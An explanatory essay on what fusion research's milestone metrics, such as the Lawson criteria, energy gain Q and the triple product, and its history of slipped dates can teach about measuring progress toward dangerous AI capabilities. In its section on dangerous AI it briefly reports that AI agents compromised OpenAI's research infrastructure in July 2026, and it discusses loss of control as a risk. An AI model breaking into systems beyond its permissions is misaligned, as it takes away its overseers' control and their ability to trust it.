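# Measuring progress toward dangerous AI: what fusion's milestone metrics can and cannot teach

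## Two ways to say how close a technology is

An announced date is the year by which a person or organisation says a technology will arrive, such as "We will sell fusion power in 2028." A milestone metric is a measured quantity, with a stated target value, that shows how far a technology is from a goal. An example is "The fuel released 70% as much energy as the laser delivered, and the goal is to pass 100%." Anyone who hears the date has to decide how far to trust the speaker, whereas the percentage is measured with instruments and doesn't depend on what anyone has promised.

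People have long both measured progress in nuclear fusion and predicted when it will arrive. Physicists have compared their experiments against the same physical conditions for decades, while a working power plant, according to an old joke, is always thirty years away. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, mostly blames budgets for the delay. AI companies also announce dates, and some of what they expect to arrive could be dangerous. A measure of how close it is that doesn't rely on the companies' word would be useful.

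### How fusion works

In fusion, light atomic nuclei merge into heavier ones and release energy, as they do in the Sun. Most experiments aim to burn a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because it is the easiest fuel to ignite. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus merge to form a helium nucleus, called an alpha particle, and release a neutron. According to Paz-Soldan, a kilogram of fusion fuel holds as much energy as six million kilograms of natural gas.

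Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they merge only when they collide very fast. That takes temperatures of up to hundreds of millions of degrees, hotter than the centre of the Sun. At these temperatures, atoms separate into nuclei and electrons, forming an electrically charged gas called a plasma. An unconfined plasma spreads out and cools almost at once, and touching a solid wall would also cool it. Confinement means keeping the plasma hot and dense long enough for many nuclei to merge.

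The Sun does this with gravity, while machines on Earth mostly use magnets or lasers. Plasma is made of charged particles, and a strong magnetic field bends their paths, so the right arrangement of magnets can keep them circling inside a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. The newer superconducting magnets have to stay extremely cold a few feet from the plasma.

Laser machines squeeze the fuel instead. The largest is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, and slides from its operator, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), describe the process. Lasers produce X-rays, which rapidly heat the surface of a small capsule of deuterium and tritium. The surface blasts outward, and the recoil drives the rest of the fuel inward, much as exhaust drives a rocket. The fuel then stops at the centre, forming a hot core inside a dense shell. If the core ignites, the burning spreads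 into the shell and releases many times the energy that went in. Only its own inertia holds the fuel in place, so all of this has to happen before the capsule flies apart.

With either method, heating the fuel from outside takes energy. Fusion is attractive as a power source largely because the fuel can start to heat itself instead, a process Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calls alpha heating. Alpha particles from the first reactions collide with the surrounding fuel and heat it, so more nuclei fuse and release more alpha particles. The fuel has ignited once this self-heating exceeds all its energy losses.

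Ignition has a second definition, which is easier to check from outside. The US National Academies count a laser experiment as ignited when the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy delivered. An experiment can meet one definition but not the other. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, describe a NIF shot from August 2021 in which the hot core ignited and the burn began to spread, but the fusion energy did not exceed the laser energy delivered.

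### Helion's date and Livermore's ratio

Helion Energy, a fusion startup in Washington State valued at $15.5 billion, is a good example of a company that announces dates for its technology. It said its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity (producing more electricity than the reactor consumes) as soon as 2024, and its first commercial plant, Orion, would supply Microsoft in 2028. In 2025 its co-founder Anthony Pancotti told Utility Dive that the company was "on track" for the 2028 commitment.

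A year later, Helion had weakened both promises, as Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. On its website, the company had replaced its prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028 with a promise of "initial operations" that year, which it did not define. A Helion director told a conference that the plant would certainly not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. For Polaris, the company had changed its goal from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which the machine could meet by turning some fusion energy into electricity, even if it used more electricity than it produced. Helion explained that the industry had never defined net electricity well.

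An outsider can conclude from this that Helion now expects things to take longer than it previously thought. But the revised wording doesn't show whether Polaris produces a tenth of the electricity it needs or nine tenths, and Neuhauser adds that Helion shares much less of its research than its competitors do. When an announced date slips, outsiders can't tell whether the delay will be one year or twenty until the years have passed.

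At NIF, the main measure of progress is the scientific energy gain, or Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel or target. The Academies' definition of ignition requires a Q above 1. In the August 2021 shot, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022), 1.9 megajoules of laser energy produced 1.3 megajoules of fusion energy, about 70% of the goal. The shot failed by that definition, but it was still very informative because it showed how far there was to go. In December 2022 a shot reached a Q of 1.5. In April 2025, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports, 2.08 megajoules of laser energy produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a Q of 4.13. That experiment repeated a target design that had earlier reached only 2.4, and the laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery.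 Q is therefore precise enough to compare two attempts at the same design.

The Q of 0.7 measured in August 2021 gave no indication that success was sixteen months away. A high Q also doesn't mean that a design would work as a power station, because Q leaves out the electricity that the laser and the rest of the building use. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, a tutorial on how physicists compare fusion experiments, warn that the underlying physical criterion is only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercial. For experiments well short of break-even, researchers usually quote the triple product of fuel density, temperature and confinement time instead of Q.

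A developer can give both kinds of statement. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a rival of Helion, aims for a gain above 10 in its test tokamak, SPARC, and expects a later plant to deliver power in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Grid connection requested for US fusion power plant*. If the plant comes late, the gain that SPARC reached will still be useful information for others.

### Language models, agents and benchmarks

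An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in text and produces text. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a survey of the evidence on AI progress, explains how companies make one. A training program feeds the model text from the internet, has it predict the missing parts, grades the predictions, and slightly adjusts the parameters in a way that should make the next predictions more accurate. It does this with trillions of pieces of data. In later rounds, people rate the model's answers, and the program adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. More recently, companies have also given models problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics puzzles, and reinforced the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers.

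AI developers choose the data and the training method but don't write particular abilities into the model, so they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Fusion physicists are better able to predict results because they have equations that connect the temperature and density of the fuel to the energy that should come out.

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by running programs or browsing the web, and use the results to decide its next step. A model alone might describe how to fix a bug in a program, while an agent can open the program, try a repair, run the tests, and start again if they fail.

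Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer and other people mostly cannot, even with half an hour of access to Google. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did slightly better than random guessing. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 70%, about level with the experts.

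A benchmark score resembles a milestone metric in that it is a number that rises and has a human score as a target, but it doesn't measure how close a model is to a definite goal. NIF's 70% in 2021 was a share of a definite amount of energy, while the 70% on GPQA Diamond is a share of the questions its makers chose to write, and the same model would have scored lower on harder ones. Benchmarks also reach what researchers call saturation, when the best models score so high that the results no longer separate them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems meant to stay out of reach, which lasted just over a year.

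### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that the company would have AI working at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028. The Information remarked at the time on how specific this was. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal, "according to our measurements". Fortune (2026) reported the claim and also noted that the metrics were OpenAI's own.

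OpenAI says it met its announced date for an automated research intern, and it may well have, but the claim is hard to check. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no set of tasks or success rate, and the evidence published with it is indirect. By mid-August the research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Agents were succeeding more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once. The definition leaves open how much direction an intern may need, so it is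 unclear whether these interventions count against the claim. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

The time horizon is probably the closest thing AI has to a running measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's promises. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced it, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March 2026, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, compared with about five hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. The time horizon has a unit, but it lacks a target value, since nobody has shown that danger begins at a particular number of hours.

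### What counts as dangerous, and what a metric would be for

Safety planners would consider a model dangerous if it could greatly help someone make mass-casualty weapons, greatly help with large cyberattacks, automate AI research, or act beyond human control.

In 2025, several AI companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a yearly expert review. It is unclear how much danger this adds, and Inside Privacy's summary of the same review notes that practical barriers to producing such weapons remain. The threat of cyberattacks is less hypothetical, because criminals already use general-purpose AI in them and AI agents have broken into real companies.

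Automated AI research is a different sort of danger because it could cause harm indirectly, by speeding up AI progress. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI systems did enough of the work of improving AI, three to five years of progress could happen in less than one year, leaving people much less time to notice and fix problems. OpenAI is pursuing such research and says it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace.

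IISD's summary of the expert review also lists loss of control among the possible malfunctions of AI. Agents make the problem harder because they take many steps without waiting for a person, so people have less chance to step in before something goes wrong. Loss of control can happen inside AI companies too. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

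A metric could have two uses here. One is to forecast when models will reach a given level of ability. This requires that the measured quantity grow steadily enough to extrapolate and that someone know which level matters. In January 2026, Cotra extrapolated the trend in time horizons and predicted that the best model's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast already looked much too low.

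The other job is to trigger safety measures. A developer or a government specifies a dangerous level of ability in advance, along with what it will do when a model reaches that level, and then keeps testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains rules of this kind. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the framework's "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. A trigger like this can work even if everyone is wrong about when the ability will arrive, provided the test is sound and the threshold is set at the right level. A smooth trend line can't serve as a trigger if nobody can say which point on it is dangerous.

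Fusion researchers get both the unit and the target from physics. A joule is the same in every laboratory, and in any machine a gain of 1 means that as much energy came out of the fuel as went in. Does AI have a comparable unit and target?

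## How fusion measures its distance from ignition

Fusion has a definite target because of a short calculation John Lawson made in 1955 at Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment. Lawson wanted to know what any fusion machine would have to achieve to be useful. He set aside how a machine might hold its fuel in place and compared the energy going into the fuel with the energy coming out. His report stayed secret until 1957, and physicists have judged their experiments against versions of his calculation ever since.

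### Deriving the ignition condition

Ignition in the physicists' sense depends on how alpha heating compares with heat loss, and both are easy to calculate for one cubic metre of fuel.

Suppose the cubic metre contains n nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. Any of the n/2 deuterium nuclei could fuse with any of the n/2 tritium nuclei, which makes n²/4 possible pairs. How often a pair fuses depends on how fast the nuclei move and how readily they merge at that speed. Physicists combine the two into one number, the reactivity ⟨σv⟩, which they look up for each temperature. Multiplying the number of pairs by the reactivity gives the number of reactions per second.

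Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), the electronvolt being the usual unit for the energy of single particles. The neutron carries off 14.1 MeV and flies straight out of the plasma. The alpha particle gets the other 3.5 MeV, and because it has an electric charge it can stay in the fuel and heat it. With Eα for the alpha particle's energy, the heating power is:

alpha heating = ¼ · n² · ⟨σv⟩ · Eα

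For the losses, physicists write temperature as an energy per particle, in thousands of electronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million degrees. A particle in a plasma at temperature T has an average energy of 3/2 T, and there is one electron for every nucleus, so the cubic metre holds 3nT of heat. The energy confinement time, τ, is the time in which the fuel would lose as much heat as it holds. A good vacuum flask has a long one and a mug has a short one. The rate of loss is:

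heat loss = 3nT / τ

Ignition requires the first quantity to be at least as large as the second. Cancelling one n and rearranging gives:

n·τ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩·Eα)

The right side depends only on temperature, so temperature determines the required product of density and confinement time. A designer can reach it with dense fuel confined for an instant or thin fuel confined for much longer. NIF's fuel burned for about a ten-billionth of a second in August 2021. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, had a confinement time of half a second in its best shot, with fuel several hundred billion times thinner.

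These two requirements, a temperature and a value of n·τ, are the Lawson criteria. Wurzel and Hsu switched from "criterion" to the plural in their 2025 update because there are two. They also note that Lawson's own target was a gain of 2, which he thought a useful reactor would need, so anyone who cites the criteria has to specify whether they mean those for ignition or for a particular gain.

Multiplying both sides by T turns the left-hand side into the triple product:

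n·T·τ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩·Eα)

At 15 keV the reactivity is about 2.74 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second. The top of the fraction is 12 × 15² = 2,700 and the bottom is 2.74 × 10⁻²² × 3,500, which gives about 2.8 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. This is close to the lowest value at any temperature. Nuclei rarely fuse in cooler fuel, and in much hotter fuel the heat that has to be replaced grows faster than the benefit from extra reactions.

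### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula ignores the X-rays that electrons give off when they pass close to nuclei. Wurzel and Hsu include them and put the lowest triple product for ignition at 2.9 × 10²¹, at 14 keV, or about 160 million degrees. At that temperature the X-rays make little difference, since they carry away only about 5% of the alpha heating. But below 4.3 keV they carry away more energy than the alpha heating supplies, whatever the density, because both grow with the square of the density. Fuel that cold can't ignite even with perfect confinement, unless something traps the X-rays.

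Real plasmas are also uneven and impure. Experimenters usually report the density and temperature at the centre, where both are highest, so these values must be higher than the formula gives to make up for the cooler fuel around them. Heavier atoms from the chamber wall radiate more strongly than the fuel and displace some of it. When Wurzel and Hsu allow for these effects in a tokamak, the triple product needed for a gain of 1 roughly doubles, to about 10²¹, and the best central temperature rises to between 20 and 27 keV. The formula also assumes that nuclei and electrons are equally hot, which they often aren't.

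For laser fusion, the same formula comes from slightly different reasoning. The hot core has no time to leak much heat, so ignition depends on whether the alpha particles can release as much energy as the core contains before it flies apart. Experimenters can measure how long the burn lasts, and when the formula uses that time, the threshold is about three times higher. Only the alpha particles released before the peak of the burn, roughly half of them, help to ignite the core. About 93% of their energy stays in the core, and they have to supply 1.4 times the core's heat for the burn to spread into the surrounding shell. Together, these factors give 2 × 1.4 / 0.93, or about 3.

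### A worked example: ST40

Tokamak Energy, a British company, has published measurements from ST40, a tokamak shaped more like a cored apple than a doughnut. At 56 milliseconds into one pulse, the centre of the plasma held 5.5 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre at 9.6 keV. Wurzel and Hsu worked out the confinement time from the energy figures. The plasma stored 35 kilojoules, but about 30% of that belonged to fast particles that hadn't yet shared their energy with the rest, which leaves 24.5 kilojoules of ordinary heat. The plasma was absorbing about 2 megawatts of heating. At that rate it takes 12 milliseconds to supply 24.5 kilojoules, so the confinement time was 12 milliseconds, and the triple product was:

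5.5 × 10¹⁹ × 9.6 × 0.012 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³

The company had reported the same figure. Even an ideal plasma needs 2.9 × 10²¹ to ignite, which is about 460 times what ST40 achieved. To reach a gain of 1, an ideal plasma needs about 70 times what ST40 achieved.

The separate factors are more informative. ST40's temperature was already about two thirds of the ideal 14 keV, so almost all of the shortfall was in density and confinement time, whose product would have to increase roughly 300-fold. A competitor or an investor could work this out from the published measurements alone.

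### Kinds of energy gain

The triple product describes the state of the fuel, while energy gain is the ratio of output to input. The kinds of gain discussed here differ mainly in where the input is measured.

Fuel gain is the fusion energy divided by the energy the fuel absorbs. Scientific gain, or Q, divides the fusion energy by all the heating energy, including the part the fuel does not absorb. Wall-plug gain divides the fusion energy by the electricity drawn from the grid to run the shot.

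In a tokamak, the plasma absorbs about 90% of the heating, so fuel gain and scientific gain are nearly the same. In laser fusion they differ greatly. *How ignition and target gain > 1 was achieved in inertial fusion*, a set of slides by the Livermore physicist Hurricane (2023), traces the energy through NIF. The capacitors take in 300 to 400 megajoules of electricity. About 2 megajoules of laser light reach the target, the fuel capsule absorbs 0.25 megajoules as X-rays, and 0.02 megajoules reach the fuel. The shot of December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules, which was about 160 times the energy in the fuel and 1.5 times the energy of the laser light, but only about 1% of the electricity.

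Researchers even use the same name for different ratios. In another talk, Hurricane (2023) used "engineering gain" for fusion energy divided by the energy the whole facility uses, which is close to wall-plug gain. Wurzel and Hsu use the term for the electricity a power plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses to keep itself running.

Their version shows why a Q of 1 is far below what a power station needs. For every unit of heating energy, a plant gets back Q units of fusion energy plus the original unit, all as heat, and a standard steam cycle turns about 40% of that into electricity. A laser that is 10% efficient, which is far better than NIF's, needs ten units of electricity to deliver one unit of light. The plant would therefore need a Q of 24 to run itself. At a Q of 100 it could sell about three times as much electricity as it used, and Wurzel and Hsu take roughly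 that Q as the minimum for practical laser fusion. For magnetic machines, which waste less of their electricity, they suggest about 20.

A plant that wasted very little energy could produce surplus electricity even with a Q below 1. If it recovered 95% of its output as electricity and turned 90% of the recycled electricity into heating, it would produce a surplus at a Q of 0.5. So Q = 1 is an important landmark in plasma physics, but it isn't the threshold for producing surplus electricity. Wurzel and Hsu would reserve the term fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment" for a wall-plug gain of 1.

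### Two definitions of ignition

Researchers couldn't agree on what ignition meant, so the US National Academies defined it as a Q above 1 in a 1997 review, and the US Department of Energy adopted that definition. Hurricane complains that people often confuse this milestone with Lawson's kind of ignition, and confuse both with a third milestone, the burning plasma, in which self-heating exceeds the heating or compression from outside.

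Which milestone comes first depends on the machine. In a tokamak, Q = 1 is the easiest milestone to reach. It requires an ideal triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰, about a sixth of what ignition needs. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so the plasma starts to burn at a Q of about 5. At ignition, the operators can turn off the external heating, which makes Q infinite, but a tokamak power plant might never need to reach ignition.

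The order is different with lasers. So little of the light's energy reaches the fuel that a shot has almost no chance of releasing as much energy as the laser delivered unless the fuel ignites first. NIF's August 2021 shot met Lawson's definition of ignition but not the Academies'. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) reports that the December 2022 shot met every definition in use. An announcement of ignition, or a bet on it, is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies a definition.

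### The records

Two tokamaks came fairly close to a Q of 1 in the 1990s. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton reached 0.28 in May 1994. In October 1997, JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.63. Wurzel and Hsu listed that as the tokamak record in 2025.

JET later set records for the fusion energy released in one shot, with 59 megajoules in December 2021 and 69 megajoules in October 2023. Q was only 0.33 and 0.37 in those shots. The researchers were aiming for long pulses rather than a higher Q, and were preparing for ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France. A tokamak can release more total energy by running for longer, so total energy is a poor measure of how close JET was to breaking even.

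NIF's Q stayed at or below 0.03 in the shots that Wurzel and Hsu list from 2013 to 2019. It reached 0.09 in February 2021, 0.69 that August, 1.5 in December 2022, 2.4 in February 2024 and 4.13 in April 2025. Some shots in between did worse. One in November 2021 released about half as much energy as the August shot, and one in September 2022 reached a Q of 0.59. By May 2025, eight shots had exceeded a Q of 1.

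The April 2025 shot still held the record when Evangelista (2026), in *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*, reported on a meeting of NIF's users in March 2026. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, later shots released less energy, including one in June 2025 that released 2.4 megajoules and one in October that released 3.6. Both had other purposes. The June shot tested a new X-ray window, and the October shot exposed samples of weapons plutonium to the neutrons.

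Debris has since damaged some of the laser's final optics. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), a set of slides by the facility's director, gives a temporary limit of 1.9 megajoules of laser energy, less than the record shot used. If funded, an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules should begin operating in 2032. Brunton expects it to allow yields above 30 megajoules, which would be a Q of about 11 or 12.

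### Where the triple product misleads

Researchers like the triple product because it puts very different machines on one scale, and on that scale fusion improved enormously over the decades in which it kept missing its schedules. But a higher triple product doesn't always mean a higher gain. These are some of the shots in Wurzel and Hsu's tables:

| Shot | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Q |
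|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR, February 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 |
| JET, October 1997 | 28 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 |
| MagLIF, 2018 | 2.6 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | none (no tritium) |
| NIF, August 2017 | 4.5 | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.03 |
| NIF, August 2021 | 10.9 | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.69 |

TFTR holds the triple-product record for tokamaks, but JET got about four times the gain with a triple product 40% lower. Density times confinement time was almost identical in the two shots, so TFTR's lead came from its higher temperature, which was well above the range where extra heat helps much. At 43 keV, the triple product needed for ignition is more than twice its minimum. Temperature probably doesn't explain the whole gap in gain, because the three central values leave out how quickly the plasma cools and thins towards its edge.

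MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, has the opposite problem. It uses a huge electric current to crush a metal cylinder around magnetised fuel. One shot in 2018 reached a triple product above 10²¹, which put it at the Q = 1 line on Wurzel and Hsu's chart of records over time. But that line assumes fuel at about 20 keV, and MagLIF's was at 2.6 keV. A mixture of deuterium and tritium fuses hundreds of times more slowly at 2.6 keV than at 20 keV, so the shot was nowhere near a gain of 1. Doubling the density makes up for halving the confinement time, but Wurzel and Hsu warn in italics that temperature "cannot be traded off with the other two quantities".

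Of the two NIF shots in the table, the 2017 shot had the higher triple product, yet the 2021 shot released more than twenty times as much energy. The difference is again due to temperature. By Wurzel and Hsu's formula, with the threefold adjustment for lasers, fuel at 4.5 keV needs a triple product of about 2.3 × 10²² to ignite, whereas fuel at 10 keV needs only about 9 × 10²¹. The 2017 shot was about a quarter short of its threshold, while the 2021 shot heated itself to 10.9 keV and was well above its threshold.

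Ignition also shortened the confinement time. As the fuel heated itself, its pressure rose and it blew apart sooner. The burn lasted 89 trillionths of a second, compared with 154 in 2017. In NIF's best shots since then, fuel that released more energy came apart faster, and the triple product fell as the yield rose. The quality of an ignited shot depends on how far the burn spreads and how much of the fuel it uses, and the triple product includes neither. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's triple-product series at August 2021 and track later shots by Q.

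Q would have been a poor guide before then. In 2017 NIF had about three quarters of the triple product it needed and was getting back 3% of its laser energy. Someone judging by Q alone could easily have decided that the project was hopeless. Small changes have large effects close to ignition. Making the capsule 8% thicker and the laser pulse 8% more energetic, with better symmetry, raised the yield from 1.37 megajoules in August 2021 to 3.15 in December 2022. The triple product, read together with the temperature, is the better measure until ignition, and Q is better from then on.

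### Five requirements for a milestone metric

Fusion's experience suggests five requirements for a good milestone metric in any field. Fusion's own measures meet some of them better than others.

1. **The target comes from theory before anyone reaches it.** Otherwise people can draw the line wherever they happen to have got to. Fusion does very well here. Lawson published his criteria more than sixty years before NIF ignited, and Hurricane reports that ignition came under the conditions where theory had predicted it. Theory was much worse at predicting what kind of machine would create those conditions. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls, who had the idea of using lasers in the 1960s, expected about 1,000 joules of laser energy to be enough. It took two million. A researcher can know precisely what the fuel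 has to do and be wrong by a factor of 2,000 about the equipment.

2. **The quantity determines the outcome.** It isn't enough for the two to have risen together in the past. Temperature and n·τ pass, because ignition follows from the energy balance once the fuel has both, give or take the corrections for real plasmas. The triple product on its own does not. And the outcome in question is only ignition or gain, not a commercial plant. Wurzel and Hsu note that most private companies have chosen designs with lower measured values because they expect those designs to make cheaper or more acceptable plants.

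3. **Different designs are comparable.** Fusion passes, but only after a lot of work. Wurzel and Hsu had to estimate central values from averages and the temperature of nuclei from that of electrons. JET and TFTR used different definitions of confinement time while a plasma was warming up, so one set of figures needed converting. For one company's device they assumed a confinement time of a millionth of a second, based on how fast the plasma flows through it, and said the assumption needed more study. A twofold difference between two kinds of machine may therefore mean very little, though a hundredfold difference certainly means something. The effort pays off for small experiments. OMEGA, a laser at the University of Rochester with about a sixtieth of NIF's energy, has only reached a Q of about 0.02, but its researchers could project from the state of the fuel that a scaled-up version of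 one shot would produce a burning plasma.

4. **The scale doesn't run out before the target.** For lasers the triple product stops being useful at ignition, which is late enough. Q then continues through 1 and on towards the 100 or so that a laser power plant would need, so the best machines still have plenty of room to improve on it.

5. **The number doesn't rise without real progress.** This is where the triple product is weakest. TFTR raised it with heat that brought little gain, and MagLIF raised it with fuel too cold to ignite. Wurzel and Hsu add that advocates of a design sometimes overstate their results by using the length of the pulse in place of the energy confinement time. Their own defences are to rely on peer-reviewed measurements wherever they can, and to refuse to combine the best temperature from one shot with the best density from a different kind of shot. Q is harder to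 inflate, since raising it takes more fusion energy or less heating energy and instruments measure both, but a speaker can still make a result look better by quoting fuel gain and calling it simply "gain".

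## What happened to fusion's announced dates

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the saying that fusion is always thirty years away by checking whether researchers in every decade expected the same wait. They searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away" and found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that gave or repeated an estimate of how long fusion would take. They used the midpoint of any range and judged from context whether each writer meant a demonstration plant, which would be the first to send fusion power to the grid, or the first commercial plant. Then they fitted curves to each set of estimates.

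On the curve for demonstration plants, the expected wait was 19.3 years in 1992, 28.3 years in 2002, 27.8 years in 2012 and 17.8 years in 2022. The expected wait for commercial plants was longest in 2001, at 53 years. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong, "technically speaking", and that progress is accelerating.

Adding each wait to the year of its estimate gives expected dates for a plant of about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The joke implies that the date recedes by one year every year, but between 1992 and 2012 it receded faster, by almost thirty years in twenty. The date has not moved since. That is an improvement, but a fixed date is only what we should expect from a project that keeps to its schedule, and nobody will know until about 2040 whether this one has.

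The early figures are shaky because only two of the quotations about demonstration plants date from before 2004. The 19.3 years for 1992 rests largely on a single remark from 1989 that fusion was "10 or 20 years away". About a dozen of the 45 publications just repeat some version of the joke. One of them, a 2011 book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away, was recorded as a forecast of fifty years. Takeda and colleagues argue that writers will pick whichever of the thirty-, forty- and fifty-year versions matches their own view. That is plausible for writers who agree with the joke, but not for one who quotes it to reject it.

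This kind of survey also can't show why the dates slipped. Finding the reasons is easier with a plan detailed enough to compare with what happened.

### The 1976 plan and its five dates

The US government published such a plan in July 1976. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) then ran the American fusion programme, and a task force under Stephen Dean, who later led the advocacy group Fusion Power Associates, did much of the planning. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five paths, which it called Logics, because Congress and the White House would decide how much to spend. Each had its own date for a demonstration plant. The costs cover the period from 1978 until the plant opens.

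| Path | Pace | Demonstration plant | Total cost (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going slowly would have cost more than going fairly fast, since a programme has to pay its running costs for every extra year.

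The dates also depended on how the research turned out. For path III, the planners projected that the tokamak programme's plant would open in 1995 if the physics and engineering went better than expected, and in 2005 if they went worse. If the results were poor enough, the programme would have to stop and reassess. ERDA warned that the plan was not "a roadmap to be followed blindly".

The administration chose a slower pace than path III and told Congress to expect a demonstration plant between 2005 and 2010, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history written for Congress's research service. The committee in charge found this slippage "unacceptable" and told ERDA to aim for the late 1990s. In October 1980 Congress passed the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which made a demonstration plant at the turn of the century national policy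 and called for an engineering test machine by 1990. Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980) reported that the Department of Energy, which had taken over the programme, had argued against an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious.

According to the Act, the faster programme would need its annual funding to double within seven years, but the money depended on yearly votes. Congress did not approve the increase, as energy prices fell and politicians lost their sense of urgency. By the 1983 budget, fusion was getting 24% less than the Act had called for, according to GAO's *Status Of DOE’s Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors. The department gave up both of the Act's machines and planned a single intermediate reactor instead, which it never built. By 1984 it was telling Congress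 that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years off.

Much the same thing happened in the 1990s. Dean (2004) recounts in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that an advisory committee recommended 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant, assuming that the budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. Congress instead cut the budget to $244 million in 1996, and the restructured programme had no target date.

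Rowberg's yearly figures for the fusion budget from 1978 to 1998 add up to about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29% of what path III required. From 1980 on, the programme received less each year than even path II called for.

### How far the missing money excuses the dates

Supporters of fusion blame the budget for the missed dates, and they have a good case. Congress found in the 1980 Act that a shortage of funds, not technical barriers, was limiting progress. Dean thinks a tokamak would probably have ignited by 2004 if the government had built the Compact Ignition Tokamak, a machine the 1990 committee had counted on. Rowberg, who had no programme to defend, also thinks it possible that a fully funded demonstration plant would have opened on time.

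ERDA made its 1998 date conditional on funding that never came, so it would be unfair to count the date as a failed prediction. But without the funding, the date was never tested, and path III might have run late even if fully funded. The best evidence on this comes from projects that did get their funding.

The plan expected TFTR, the Princeton tokamak, to start in mid-1981. Congress paid for it, and it produced its first plasma in December 1982, only about a year and a half late. According to GAO, the department then hoped to reach break-even, a Q of 1, in 1986. TFTR's best Q was 0.28, in 1994, and it shut down three years later. Rowberg notes that the tests meant to prove fusion feasible on TFTR were postponed several times. Tight budgets may explain some of the delay, but they hardly explain why TFTR fell so far short of break-even.

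NIF is an even better test, because the nuclear weapons programme funded it much more generously. In 2004, while the laser was under construction, Dean wrote that it was meant to ignite a target around 2010. The first ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without success. NIF achieved ignition in 2021 or 2022, depending on the definition, eleven or twelve years late. The project had the money and a finished laser, but the fuel didn't behave as the designers' simulations had predicted.

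Dates also slipped while funding was rising. Congress raised the fusion budget from $33 million in 1972 to $312 million in 1977, far faster than inflation. In 1974, during that rise, officials moved their estimate for a demonstration plant from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s.

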